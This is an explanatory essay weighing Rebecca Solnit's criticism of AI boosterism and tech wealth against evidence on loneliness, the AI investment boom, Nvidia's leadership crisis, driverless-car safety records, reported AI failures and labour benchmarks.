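# Rebecca Solnit on AI boosterism and whom artificial intelligence serves

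## Rebecca Solnit and the origins of her criticism of technology

Rebecca Solnit (born 1961) is an American essayist, historian and activist. She grew up near San Francisco, moved to the city in 1980 and still lives there. She has written more than 25 books about walking, feminism, disasters, western and Indigenous history and the uses of hope. The best known include *Men Explain Things to Me*, *Hope in the Dark* and *A Paradise Built in Hell*. She also writes a newsletter, *Meditations in an Emergency*, and in 2026 she has used it to attack the companies that build and sell artificial intelligence.

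Solnit has long written about technology. *River of Shadows*, her book on the photographer Eadweard Muybridge and the "technological Wild West", won the National Book Critics Circle Award in criticism, according to her short biography at ZNetwork. She now opposes AI boosterism, the promotion of AI that stresses its benefits and inevitability and plays down its drawbacks and failures. Much of that promotion concerns generative AI, software that produces text, images or code after training on very large collections of existing work. Solnit thinks the promises mainly benefit the technology's owners, at the expense of workers, democracy, human contact and the climate.

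She makes this case in essays, columns and interviews. She is not a technical researcher, and her views on AI do not form a policy programme. When Kelly Hayes, in *Hope Is Not Naive*, a podcast interview from spring 2026, asked about her work, Solnit said that being an essayist means asking what things mean, how they matter and how they connect. That makes her wide-ranging and also somewhat hard to pin down. Her premises lie scattered over many pieces, and her evidence is often a news report or something she saw from her bicycle. The main texts, oldest first, are:

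- "Finding Time", an essay for Orion Magazine that predates the others
- *Google Invades* (*London Review of Books*, February 2013), on San Francisco as seen from the Google Bus
- *Diary: In the Day of the Postman* (*London Review of Books*, 29 August 2013), which she republished in her newsletter on 9 October 2026 as *We're Breaking Up*
- "In the Shadow of Silicon Valley" (London Review of Books, 8 February 2024)
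- "What technology takes from us – and how to take it back" (*The Guardian*, 29 January 2026)
- the interview with Hayes, on Solnit's book *The Beginning Comes After the End* (March 2026)
- *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (newsletter, 19 September 2026), which takes up warnings of catastrophe from inside the AI industry
- *Tech Kings vs. No Kings* (newsletter, 19 November 2026), on the industry's wealth and its ties to the Trump administration

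A few more terms come up often in the debate she has joined. A data centre is a building full of computers that trains and runs AI systems and uses large amounts of electricity. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and an existential risk is a danger that could kill all of humanity or permanently ruin its future. Some critics see companies' warnings about such dangers as marketing, because they also advertise how powerful the product is. People who speak of an AI bubble mean that investment in AI exceeds what it will earn and may collapse.

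Solnit developed the core of her argument while writing about telephones and email, when little of this vocabulary had reached general readers.

### Between solitude and communion

Solnit began the 2013 essay by writing that human character had changed "in or around June 1995". The line adapts Virginia Woolf's remark about December 1910, as Sven Birkerts pointed out in his review of the collection that reprinted the essay. The date stands for the last moment before most people had the internet and a mobile phone.

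She describes life before then mostly in terms of time. The post came once a day and the news came at fixed hours. People generally assumed that someone on the telephone was doing nothing else. Many people also kept the same schedule and relied on the same few news sources, so they were at least discussing the same events.

She then traces a decline in stages, which she does not blame on technology in general. She writes that earlier inventions expanded communication, and that email at first improved on the letter by keeping its intimacy and adding the speed of a telegraph. Then emails shrank into something like text messages. Phone calls moved to mobiles, with poor sound and both people only half paying attention. Exchanges between two people became posts for a crowd, and people could see how popular each of their posts was.

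Solnit concludes that the new devices crowd out both solitude, being properly alone with one's thoughts, and communion, being wholly with someone else. Constant messaging falls between the two. It relieves the fear of being alone "without risking real connection", and it fills the empty stretches, such as a walk or time at a train window, in which people used to think. Her complaint is about the depth of contact, so she can accept the objection that people with phones are in touch more than anyone in history.

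Solnit acknowledges that the devices gave many people a voice that no censor could stop. Activists used email to organise the 1999 shutdown of the World Trade Organization meeting in Seattle, Facebook helped the Arab Spring in its first phase, and Occupy Wall Street started as a Twitter hashtag. She also found old friends on Facebook who might never have resurfaced. But she says the decisive part of the political movements still happened through people gathering in public, and she suspects that Occupy drew some of its energy from young Americans discovering what it felt like to be together in a square.

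The essay offers little evidence for so large a claim. Solnit cites a *Boston Globe* report on an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, in which students who received text messages during a test scored 20 per cent lower than students whose phones were off. This is good evidence that interruptions hurt test performance, but it tells us little about whether friendships have become shallower. Her other evidence is her own experience and that of "nearly everyone I know". She also observes that older people are less affected, that the very young hardly know life was ever different, and that people in the middle, like her, feel the loss. We would expect this pattern if something valuable had vanished and only one generation could compare, but ordinary nostalgia would also produce it, and the essay gives no way to distinguish the two.

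Toward the end of the essay, Solnit turns to ownership, writing that a corporation now stands between any two people who make contact, reads their mail to sell them things and shares information with the government. She set the point aside in 2013 as "another subject", but it has since become her main one. When she republished the essay in October 2026, she called it "only too timely", including its mockery of smart glasses, which Google was developing when she wrote it and Meta now sells.

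### Why the losses go unnoticed

It is odd that people barely protested if they were giving up something so important. Solnit had already offered an explanation in "Finding Time". She says that advertisers, technophiles and profiteers justify the losses in the name of Efficiency, Convenience, Profitability and Security, which she calls the four horsemen of her apocalypse. She uses the biblical joke to make an argument about language.

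Any activity has an overt purpose and also produces by-products. Musicians who rehearse together get a song and one another's company. A person in a bookshop may find the book she came for, or one she had no idea she wanted. A new technology typically achieves the overt purpose faster or more cheaply but loses the by-products. Websites let musicians who have never met record tracks for the same song, and an online store takes the buyer straight to the title she typed in. Sellers can call the technology fast, safe or convenient, but nobody has developed a vocabulary for the by-products because nobody earns money from them. "It is difficult to value what cannot be named," Solnit writes in Orion, and so buyers choose the benefit they can name despite what they lose.

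Her longest example is walking. Drivers can easily list what a car provides: speed, privacy, control and a feeling of safety. Walkers get exercise and small encounters, and their presence makes the street safer for others, but they have trouble putting these benefits in a phrase. Car makers and petrol companies pay for a whole language of driving, but no comparable sponsor promotes walking, which is free.

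This seems to me the most durable idea in her early writing on technology, and also the easiest to abuse. Solnit says that some of the things that matter here are ones that "computers cannot measure". If so, a sceptic who doesn't feel the loss can't check it, and someone who gladly shops from home because the nearest bookshop is forty miles away can always be told that she lacks the words for what she is missing. A writer at The Nation, in *The Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse*, admired the essay's insights but found it more a sermon than opinion journalism, with too many links to Solnit's long-standing complaints about cars and consumerism. The criticism is fair about the tone. But some of the by-products she has in mind can be measured, since researchers can ask people how lonely they are and how often they see their friends.

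### The great withdrawal

In her 2024 London Review of Books essay, Solnit applied the same reasoning to a whole city, San Francisco. She writes that its people still live close together but increasingly avoid strangers and surprises, as if they lived in a suburb. She calls this change "the great withdrawal."

Much of the essay is well-observed detail. Solnit opens with driverless cars, which have nobody inside to wave to. Supermarkets have self check-outs, and cameras read licence plates where toll-takers used to sit. She remembers a small liquor and grocery store whose owner hung up pictures of the locals at his annual barbecue and kept a ledger so that elderly customers could pay at the end of the month. People got to know each other through shops like that. In the cafés of the 1980s and 1990s, people read, chatted or watched each other; now, in those that young white people frequent,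 she sees every customer staring silently at an Apple product. Some cafés have removed their tables, partly because people were using them as free offices. On the street, many people seem to flinch when a stranger speaks to them, and she has come to avoid such small exchanges herself.

Solnit infers that technology companies caused this isolation in two ways. Their products removed occasions for strangers to deal with each other, and their advertising taught people to regard going out as dangerous, inefficient and inconvenient, drawing on the same concerns she called horsemen in her *Orion* essay. She says the internet, smartphones and social media have all increased isolation, though none was created for that purpose.

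Two outside sources support Solnit's argument. Vivek Murthy, then the US surgeon general, had declared loneliness a crisis and listed the internet, smartphones and social media among its causes. The American Booksellers Association reported that the shift of spending to Amazon displaced 136,000 shops in 2021. The association's members compete with Amazon, however, and its figure counts only shops. No one knows how many conversations were lost with them.

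Solnit mentions several rival causes in passing. The Covid-19 pandemic kept people apart, and white-collar workers stayed at home afterwards. High rents drove out shops and residents, though she blames the tech boom for much of that too. She adds that the sight of people living on the pavement may have made others reluctant to go out. I don't think she says how much each of these contributed.

Solnit says small exchanges with strangers are much more welcome in New Orleans, and even in New York, than in San Francisco. But people in New Orleans carry the same phones and order from the same Amazon, so if the devices were enough to cause the withdrawal, it should have happened there too. Her account can still hold if the damage depends on something particular to San Francisco, such as its concentration of tech employees and tech money, or a local coolness that the phones made worse. That is a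 narrower claim than her general remarks about technology suggest.

To reach her political conclusion, Solnit adds that she has "long believed" that democracy depends in part on living alongside strangers and people unlike oneself, and on feeling some common ground with them. The internet, she argues, lets people leave mixed company for like-minded groups, some of which exist to hate outsiders, and anonymity makes them less restrained. She states the belief about democracy more than she defends it. It is plausible, and it fits her 2013 examples of movements that needed people in a public square. It is less clear whether a chat at the till supports democracy in the same way, since a corner shop's customers are mostly neighbours and may be rather alike.

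### From smartphones to AI companions

By 2026 the industry was selling AI substitutes for human company. Solnit told Hayes that Silicon Valley offers people an AI girlfriend, therapist or grief counsellor on the theory that there aren't enough humans to go around. She found this absurd on a planet of eight billion people. She sees a "distribution problem" rather than a scarcity of people, and believes the companies now selling the remedy helped create the problem when they rearranged everyone's lives around the internet. She was hopeful because she sees people of all ages deliberately reconnecting in person, and she would like that to grow into a movement on the scale of Occupy.

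Some academics have a similar suspicion. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that AI companion products can turn intimacy into a commodity through emotionally manipulative design. The paper is theoretical, though, and does not measure whether users become lonelier.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Participants were randomly assigned to a text version or one of two voice versions, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Whichever version they had, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This appears to be what Solnit would predict, but participants chose how long to talk, so lonely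 people may simply have talked more. The random assignment provides stronger evidence for a smaller result, that personal conversations raised loneliness slightly compared with open-ended ones and tended to lower emotional dependence.

The trial had no group without a chatbot, and its software is now well out of date, so her worry about AI companions remains reasonable but unproven. The trial has no bearing on self check-outs, vanished grocers or manners in San Francisco cafés, and her case about those still depends mainly on what she has seen.

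## Wealth, political power and the owners of AI

In 2013 Solnit set aside the question of who owns the technology. She took it up in her 2024 London Review of Books essay, and her argument there recurs in what she now writes about AI. She argues, roughly, that a handful of people own technology that everyone else has to use, that wealth on that scale buys political influence, and that the public has little way of holding the owners to account. In her account, the owners therefore build technology to suit themselves, whether or not it helps other people.

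### Feudalism in San Francisco

Solnit writes that by producing extremes of wealth, the tech industry is bringing back "a kind of feudalism, with a few powerful figures accountable to no one". She adds that "you can't really be in favour of both democracy and billionaires". Democracy requires that people have an equal opportunity to take part, and extreme wealth gives a few people advantages that nobody else can match.

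Solnit gives many examples of billionaires using their wealth and power. Elon Musk used Starlink, the satellite internet service run by his company SpaceX, first for and then against the Ukrainian army in its war with Russia. Peter Thiel, who founded Palantir, a data company that helps the US Department of Homeland Security watch immigrants, wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. In 2022 the billionaires William Oberndorf and David Sacks helped fund the successful campaign to recall San Francisco's district attorney, Chesa Boudin. Donors gave that campaign $7 million, 80 per cent of it in sums of $50,000 or more. A consortium of billionaires also quietly spent about $800 million on 50,000 acres of farmland in Solano County, north-east of San Francisco, for a planned new city.

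These cases don't all support her argument equally well. Musk's is the strongest, because no voter or legislator had given him a say in how Ukraine fought. Voters decided the recall, and Solnit shows that rich people paid for most of the campaign but not that their money changed the result. In Solano County, the money had not worked when she wrote. Residents had fought the plan, and the county government had said it would not rezone the land.

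Her reasons also don't fully support her line about democracy and billionaires. They concern wealth that turns into political power, which a country could try to prevent by limiting donations or publicly funding campaigns. Sweden has many billionaires for its size and remains one of the world's healthier democracies. But the United States has few such barriers, and her complaint has become easier to document there since 2024.

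The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil*, a 2026 polemic that shares much of Solnit's outlook, compiles figures on the tech industry's political influence. In 2020, 98 per cent of the industry's political donations went to Democrats. By late 2025, the non-profit Public Citizen found that nearly three-quarters of the industry's political spending was going to Republicans. Musk alone accounted for almost half of the industry's total. He and three other tech chiefs gave a combined $26 million to Donald Trump's second inauguration and his planned White House ballroom. Over about a decade, the industry also rose from fourth to second among lobbying industries.

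Even so, Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections of November 2026. The money seems to buy access more reliably than votes. The New Republic cites a Bloomberg report that senior White House officials call the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz before anyone else outside government when they consider a move that could affect tech companies' AI plans.

### Nvidia and the White House

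Solnit applied the argument to AI in *Tech Kings vs. No Kings*, published on 19 November 2026. A week earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, amid a personal scandal that also raised national security concerns. Supporters then petitioned the board online to take him back. Solnit noticed that Musk's name came first and that shareholders and business partners filled the top of the list of signatories, which she described as "tech looking after its own."

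The petition may have had a wider following than that suggests. CBS News' *Petition to bring back Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* counted more than 170,000 signatures, almost 9,000 of them from current Nvidia employees. But nobody could verify the signatures, according to Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia's board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026).

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang four days after Solnit's newsletter. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, reports that the board's chair had insisted only days before that it did not intend to bring him back. The company said it had received input from "senior levels of the United States government" and was now confident that Huang posed no national security risk. Trump told CNBC, "I convinced them." Mollman, in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, cites a Semafor report that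 Trump had dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang.

This supports Solnit better than the petition did. When she wrote, one of the most powerful men in the industry had just lost his job, which suggests he was accountable to someone. Then President Trump stepped in and the board gave way. Trump also had money at stake. Madhani and Rugaber (2026), in *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*, report that he held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025, up from at most $1.3 million a year earlier. The White House says outside institutions manage his portfolio automatically and that he has no influence over it. Trump said he stepped in because Huang's departure was driving down the stock market and could give China the lead in AI.

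Solnit describes a "near-merger" of Silicon Valley and the Trump administration, and calls such mergers of business and government typical of authoritarianism. As an example, she quotes the historian Heather Cox Richardson on export controls. US law bans the sale of Nvidia's advanced chips to China, but Chinese firms can rent the same chips in data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The Biden administration tried to close the loophole, and Trump revoked its rules. According to the *New York Times* reporting that Richardson cites, Cantor Fitzgerald, the firm that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used to head and his sons now run, has invested in some of those data centres.

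The word "merger" suggests more unity than the administration has shown. *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"* (Croucher, 2026) describes a fight between the camps of Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted to cut China off from advanced American technology. Bessent called for a "dramatic shake-up" at Nvidia, then helped persuade the board to take Huang back. The companies also do not always get the better deal. The government has taken a stake in Intel and secured 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from sales of older chips to China.

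Solnit's historical comparisons conflict. In 2024 she wrote of feudalism, in which lords hold power that the crown cannot easily check. In the newsletter she says feudalism is popular among Silicon Valley's elite, but she also likens the industry to an absolute monarchy. The Nvidia affair fits her worry about unaccountable power, but the tech elite needed Trump, who held much of that power.

Members of both parties also openly attacked Trump's intervention. *Trump's intervention on behalf of Jensen Huang gives Democrats another 2028 target* (Cooper and Kinnard, 2026) quotes several possible presidential candidates who called it corrupt or a threat to national security. Several investigations of Nvidia and Huang continue. This is more accountability than Solnit's comparison with absolute monarchy suggests, though none of it has reversed the decision so far.

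Solnit wrote that Huang "knowingly violated a US law" on selling chips to China, but no public finding supports this. The Justice Department's criminal investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, and the passage she quotes from Richardson describes a legal loophole. According to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026), Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. Trump was hardly neutral, but he also told Nvidia to continue its internal inquiry into whether it had complied with the export rules.

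Solnit's newsletter also says Musk has gone back to manipulating Starlink in ways that hurt Ukraine. President Zelenskyy said in November that restrictions had returned, according to Euronews' *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (2026). Who ordered the earlier limits in October is disputed. People familiar with the matter said it was Musk's decision, according to CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*. Two US officials and a Western one traced the order to the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). (Starshield is SpaceX's service for governments.) If the officials are right, the episode would show how much a government can do through one man's company, rather than a private citizen overruling a government.

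### The AI bubble

Solnit argues that the AI boom, "widely thought to be a bubble", has propped up the US stock market during Trump's second term and "siphoned off investment in other industries". She thinks its benefits go to Huang and his fellow oligarchs, while its collapse "could hit us all".

She is right about the stock market. Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Their value more than tripled while the rest of the market rose by about half (Furman, *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, 2026). During Huang's brief absence, the market had one of its worst weeks since the 2008 financial crisis, and the S&P 500 rose 4.7 per cent on the day he returned. An economy looks precarious when one executive's job can move share prices that far.

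The claim about other industries is plausible but harder to establish. Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. At the economy's present size, the difference is well over $200 billion a year. Spending on new factories dropped 22 per cent over the past year. He also describes how AI could be responsible. The boom adds demand to an economy already near full employment, so the Federal Reserve keeps interest rates higher to contain inflation, which makes borrowing more expensive for housing and other investment. But tariffs and half-empty offices could have produced some of the decline, and we can't determine from these figures alone how much of it is due to data centres.

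The data centre boom has added little to the American economy. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model to compare today's economy with one without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. Imports account for most of the gap. A chip made in Taiwan counts as American investment when a company installs it, but statisticians subtract it as an import because it was not produced in the United States. Including spending by people whose shares have risen brings the total increase in GDP to about 0.6 per cent.

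Furman's estimate leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, which he thinks are beginning to appear but are "debatable and not large". He also warns that the estimate comes from a single model.

In the same model, a crash would be milder than Solnit fears. If the building stopped and the AI stock gains vanished, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, which is not a recession. Furman does not treat this as settled, and the way companies now pay for the buildings is a good reason for doubt. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will exceed $800 billion in 2026, up from about $97 billion in 2020, and will for the first time be more than the cash their businesses bring in. The companies are turning to leases, joint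 ventures and private loans, which add debt and make it harder to see who would owe what if things went wrong.

This means that people who never chose to invest in AI could share the losses. It doesn't prove that AI is a bubble, since railways and factories also cost money years before they earned any.

### Who controls AI, who profits and who benefits

Solnit tends to run three things together: control of AI, profit from it and benefit from using it. The evidence differs for each.

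A few companies decide what the leading AI systems do and where to build data centres. Infrastructure funds, private equity firms and banks now own or lend against many of the buildings, but this doesn't much change who has control. These investors and lenders depend on the same few companies as tenants, and they take on some of the risk without gaining any obvious say over the technology.

AI's profits reach more people than the word "oligarchs" suggests, though unevenly. Madhani and Rugaber report that the richest tenth of American families own roughly 85 per cent of stock wealth. That tenth is more than ten million households. Everyone else owns the remaining 15 per cent or so, much of it in retirement accounts. Data centres have also pushed up wages for electricians and plumbers. But demand for chips has made phones, laptops and games consoles more expensive, including for people who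 own no shares.

The economist Paul Krugman makes a charge similar to Solnit's, calling AI a technology "of, by and for oligarchs". Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, replies that ordinary Americans already receive substantial benefits. He points to growing construction employment, with the largest gains in the trades that data centres need, and argues that Krugman ignored the boom's benefits to public finances and consumers. He also cites research that found large gains to households from online shopping and fast internet access, which private companies sold for profit. The loss of shops that Solnit describes is a cost, but it does not cancel those gains. Smith concedes that ordinary people could be getting more from AI and that nobody knows how it will affect the distribution of wealth in the long run.

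Benefits to users are the hardest to measure. Someone who gets a clear explanation of a medical letter from a free chatbot may value it highly, but almost none of that value enters GDP, so Furman's small number can't show that AI does little for its users. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that use is growing rapidly among both consumers and firms, which at least suggests people find it useful. They also find that most firms use it lightly or not at all, and that its effects on national productivity were still small in June 2026, when they did most of their analysis.

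The best reply to Solnit is that a technology can do the public much good even if its owners are selfish. Avital Balwit made this argument about driverless cars in a letter to the London Review of Books. Solnit had written that companies want the cars mainly to keep the money that drivers used to earn. Balwit answered that 42,915 people died in American car crashes in 2021 and that, on the limited data available, driverless cars kill far fewer people per mile. If so, the cars would save lives whatever their owners' motives. A second letter, by Jan Grue, was closer to Solnit's side. He wrote that companies promote the cars as a help to disabled people, but asked who would fasten the straps that hold a wheelchair in place.

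Stewart Brand, who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog* and remains an optimist about technology, made a similar reply in The New Republic, citing Wikipedia, the Internet Archive and open-source software as proof that computing still spreads power widely. All three benefit the public, but volunteers and non-profits sustain the first two, so those two are better arguments for other kinds of ownership than for the present one.

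Solnit's texts support at least part of an answer to the argument that people benefit from the technology. She has never denied that people benefit from the devices, and in 2013 she granted that they had given many people a voice. Her objection in 2024 was to power without accountability, and useful products do not make their owners accountable. A tenant could eat well under a generous lord and still have no say in how he ruled. On this view, the benefits last only as long as the owners' interests match the public's.

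A company can profit when its users are harmed. According to The New Republic, Reuters obtained an internal Meta document that attributed 10 per cent of the company's revenue to advertisements for scams and banned goods. A Meta spokesperson called the document "rough and overly inclusive". Meta barred advertisers only if it was at least 95 per cent certain of fraud, and charged other suspects a higher rate. The Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz explained that the higher rate was meant to deter them, but when scammers paid it, Meta earned more from them than from honest advertisers. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions has less reason to tolerate such harm, because the people harmed would be its paying customers.

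## Workers, creators and the promises made for AI

Solnit's main example of technology taking jobs is the driverless taxi. In her 2024 London Review of Books essay, she gives the usual public reasons for it, which are that it removes human error and lets disabled people travel independently. She finds the saving on drivers' wages a more convincing reason, and says owners have used automation to raise their profits since the Luddites protested against mechanical looms.

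### Driverless cars

Solnit disputes the promise that driverless cars are safe mainly by citing one accident. In October 2023 a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman whom another car had just struck. The Cruise car then began a routine manoeuvre to pull over and dragged her twenty feet. It could not detect that it was on top of a person, and rescuers had to lift it off her. Solnit adds that firefighters had seen driverless cars try to park on their hoses, and that one car had kept emergency vehicles from reaching the victims of a shooting. People at the scene can't tell a driverless car to move and have to contact the company instead.

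In a letter replying to Solnit, Avital Balwit asked readers to compare driverless cars with human drivers. The American road deaths she cited included 13,384 from drunk driving and 3,522 from distracted driving, and software doesn't get drunk or text. She also asked how many people human drivers had dragged, and why that shouldn't appal us just as much. That's a fair question, particularly about this accident, because a human driver had hit the woman first.

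Balwit signed the letter with only her name and city. Six weeks later, in *My last three years of work*, she wrote that she worked at "a frontier AI company" (Balwit, 2024). On 4 June, *25-year-old Anthropic employee says she may only have 3 years left* (Royle, 2024) identified her as chief of staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. She probably already worked in the AI industry when she defended driverless cars, but Anthropic doesn't make cars, and her argument depends on publicly available figures.

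The evidence has grown a great deal since then, mostly in her favour. The best independent figures come from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It covers about 50 million miles that cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024. Per mile, they had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police than human drivers in the same four cities, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. In San Francisco, Solnit's city, the overall reduction was smaller, at 35 per cent.

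Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, whereas human drivers leave around half of all crashes unreported, so the researchers couldn't just count crash reports. They went through 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and kept the 22 per cent that a reasonable person would probably have reported, for instance because an airbag had gone off. This required judgement, but the misjudgements would have to be very large to produce a gap of 68 per cent.

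Waymo's own peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. It found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The newest figures cover more than 220 million miles through March 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, though they drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance.

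Deaths are harder to judge. Balwit wrote that driverless cars kill far fewer people per mile, but in April 2024 there was not enough data to show this. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so the 42,915 deaths in 2021 come to about one for every 70 million miles. Waymo had not driven that far without a human driver by the end of 2024, and even a record with no deaths would have proved little. At the human rate, 220 million miles would produce about three deaths, which is still a small number for comparison. The fall in serious injuries is indirect evidence that she was likely right.

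The good record also belongs only to Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Its competitors don't, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any of them, including Cruise, whose car dragged the woman in San Francisco. Cruise had 50 crashes serious enough to count, but nobody outside the company can say whether that was many for the distance its cars drove. Solnit's complaint that the public can't hold technology companies to account has some force here, because the law requires companies to report their crashes but not their mileage.

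Crash rates also leave out some of what worried her, such as a car blocking an ambulance, which can happen without a collision. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over their handling of school buses. Waymo's cars had driven past stopped buses with flashing red lights, and the company had issued new software to prevent this. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

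### Who gets the drivers' wages

Even if driverless taxis are much safer, their safety doesn't determine who gets the money once paid to drivers. If a driver used to get $10 of a $20 fare, the company can now spend that $10 on sensors, cleaning and remote staff, and may have some left over. If several companies compete, much of the remainder will probably go into lower fares, but a company that dominates the city can keep more of it. The city could also tax the rides and use the revenue to retrain drivers.

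Balwit and Solnit can both be right, because Balwit's figures concern whether people should want driverless cars on the road, while Solnit's remark concerns who gains from them. Solnit is wrong only if she infers from the profit motive that the safety benefit is a pretence. A company can save on drivers' wages only while its cars are safe enough to stay on the road, and Cruise withdrew all 950 of its driverless vehicles after the accident.

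In her essay the month after her letter, Balwit says she expects AI to do almost every economically useful task, and she asks whether people could be happy without jobs. Her answer, which draws on studies of retirement, plant closures and temporary layoffs in the pandemic, is fairly hopeful. But she first assumes that a universal basic income or other transfers will meet everyone's financial needs, which she admits "may feel like cheating". She also notes that no government has adopted an answer as official policy. This matters most for Solnit, since a taxi driver who loses her income in 2026 can't live on a transfer that no legislature has passed.

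The promise to disabled passengers has a different problem. Jan Grue, whose letter asked who would fasten the straps on a wheelchair, argued that much "autonomous" technology assumes a customer who isn't disabled. He thinks disability depends partly on social arrangements, so a machine can't remove the need for other people's help. His example fits Solnit's older argument about by-products. A passenger pays a driver for transport and gets help with the straps at no extra charge. A driverless car company could send an attendant, but then it would have to pay someone again. Grue's objection doesn't apply to every disabled passenger. A blind passenger who can get in and out unaided might value a car that never refuses a guide dog.

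### The failures Solnit lists

By September 2026 Solnit was writing about AI more broadly and collecting examples of it doing work badly. In her newsletter she mentions companies that rehired staff, a legal brief with invented witnesses, a false military report and a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth. The evidence for these examples varies considerably.

The legal brief is the best documented example. Stephen Aarons, a Santa Fe lawyer, was appealing a client's murder conviction before the New Mexico Supreme Court. He gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials and expected what he called "a bulletproof summary" (Scarcella, 2026, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*). The brief he filed contained testimony from people who did not exist. The court's order in *State v. Sandoval* names four of them, including two supposed police officers.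 The order also lists false testimony attributed to three other people and two earlier decisions that the brief misrepresented (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief*). Aarons admitted that he hadn't checked any of it. The court held him in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to the disciplinary board. His client, who is serving a life sentence, now has a public defender.

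Solnit's account of the military report is less exact. She writes that the US nearly started a war with China because a report prepared with AI "fantasized" that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components. The story comes from Lillis and Cohen's CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), which describes a report that circulated in the spring, during the war with Iran. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. But according to The Straits Times' summary of the CNN story, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an analyst misidentified the cargo in a report prepared with AI's help. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and only one of them was the source of the phrase about almost starting a war. The incident is alarming, but it's unclear how much the software contributed to the mistake.

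Solnit says there have been "lots of stories" in 2026 about workers being rehired, but she links to only one, which is too few to judge how common this is. In that story, *Tech Startups* reported that Ford took back 350 veteran engineers after AI fell short in quality control.

No court has yet decided the lawsuit against UnitedHealth. The families of elderly patients accuse the company of using an AI model to override doctors and deny care, despite knowing that the model had "a 90% error rate". Solnit correctly quotes this as an accusation. The complaint bases the figure on denials that patients appealed, more than nine in ten of which were overturned. This is disturbing if true, but it isn't the error rate for all the model's predictions. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and according to the complaint, only a tiny fraction of patients do. UnitedHealth says the tool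 helps to plan care and does not decide coverage.

These examples can refute a promise that AI is reliable enough to use unchecked. They also show that experienced people will trust it in serious matters, and a company's advice to verify the output doesn't help much if busy people ignore it. But we can't use these examples to estimate how often AI fails, because newspapers report the brief with imaginary policemen and not the many briefs that were fine. Failures can also go uncounted, as when no judge notices a mistake or a patient never appeals.

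A list of failures also leaves out how well people do the same work. Balwit writes that the relevant comparison is with "the human who would otherwise do that task", who may be tired, expensive or not very good. She applied the same standard to cars. Waymo's record over millions of miles can be compared with human driving, but Solnit offers no such comparison for her examples.

### Can AI do the work badly and still take the jobs?

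The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. It counts how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

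A client who picked the best of these agents would still be worse off on most projects, so Solnit has reason to distrust sellers who promise that AI will fully replace workers. But her examples are ageing quickly, because the software behind a failure in early 2026 may be much weaker than what the same company can buy by December. The argument that workers are safe because AI is incompetent would have looked very strong in October 2025, but it looks much weaker now.

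Doing tasks well doesn't necessarily produce much that people want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Besides writing the code, someone has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. The 180 per cent figure is true, but a company that advertises it tells people little about how much the public benefits.

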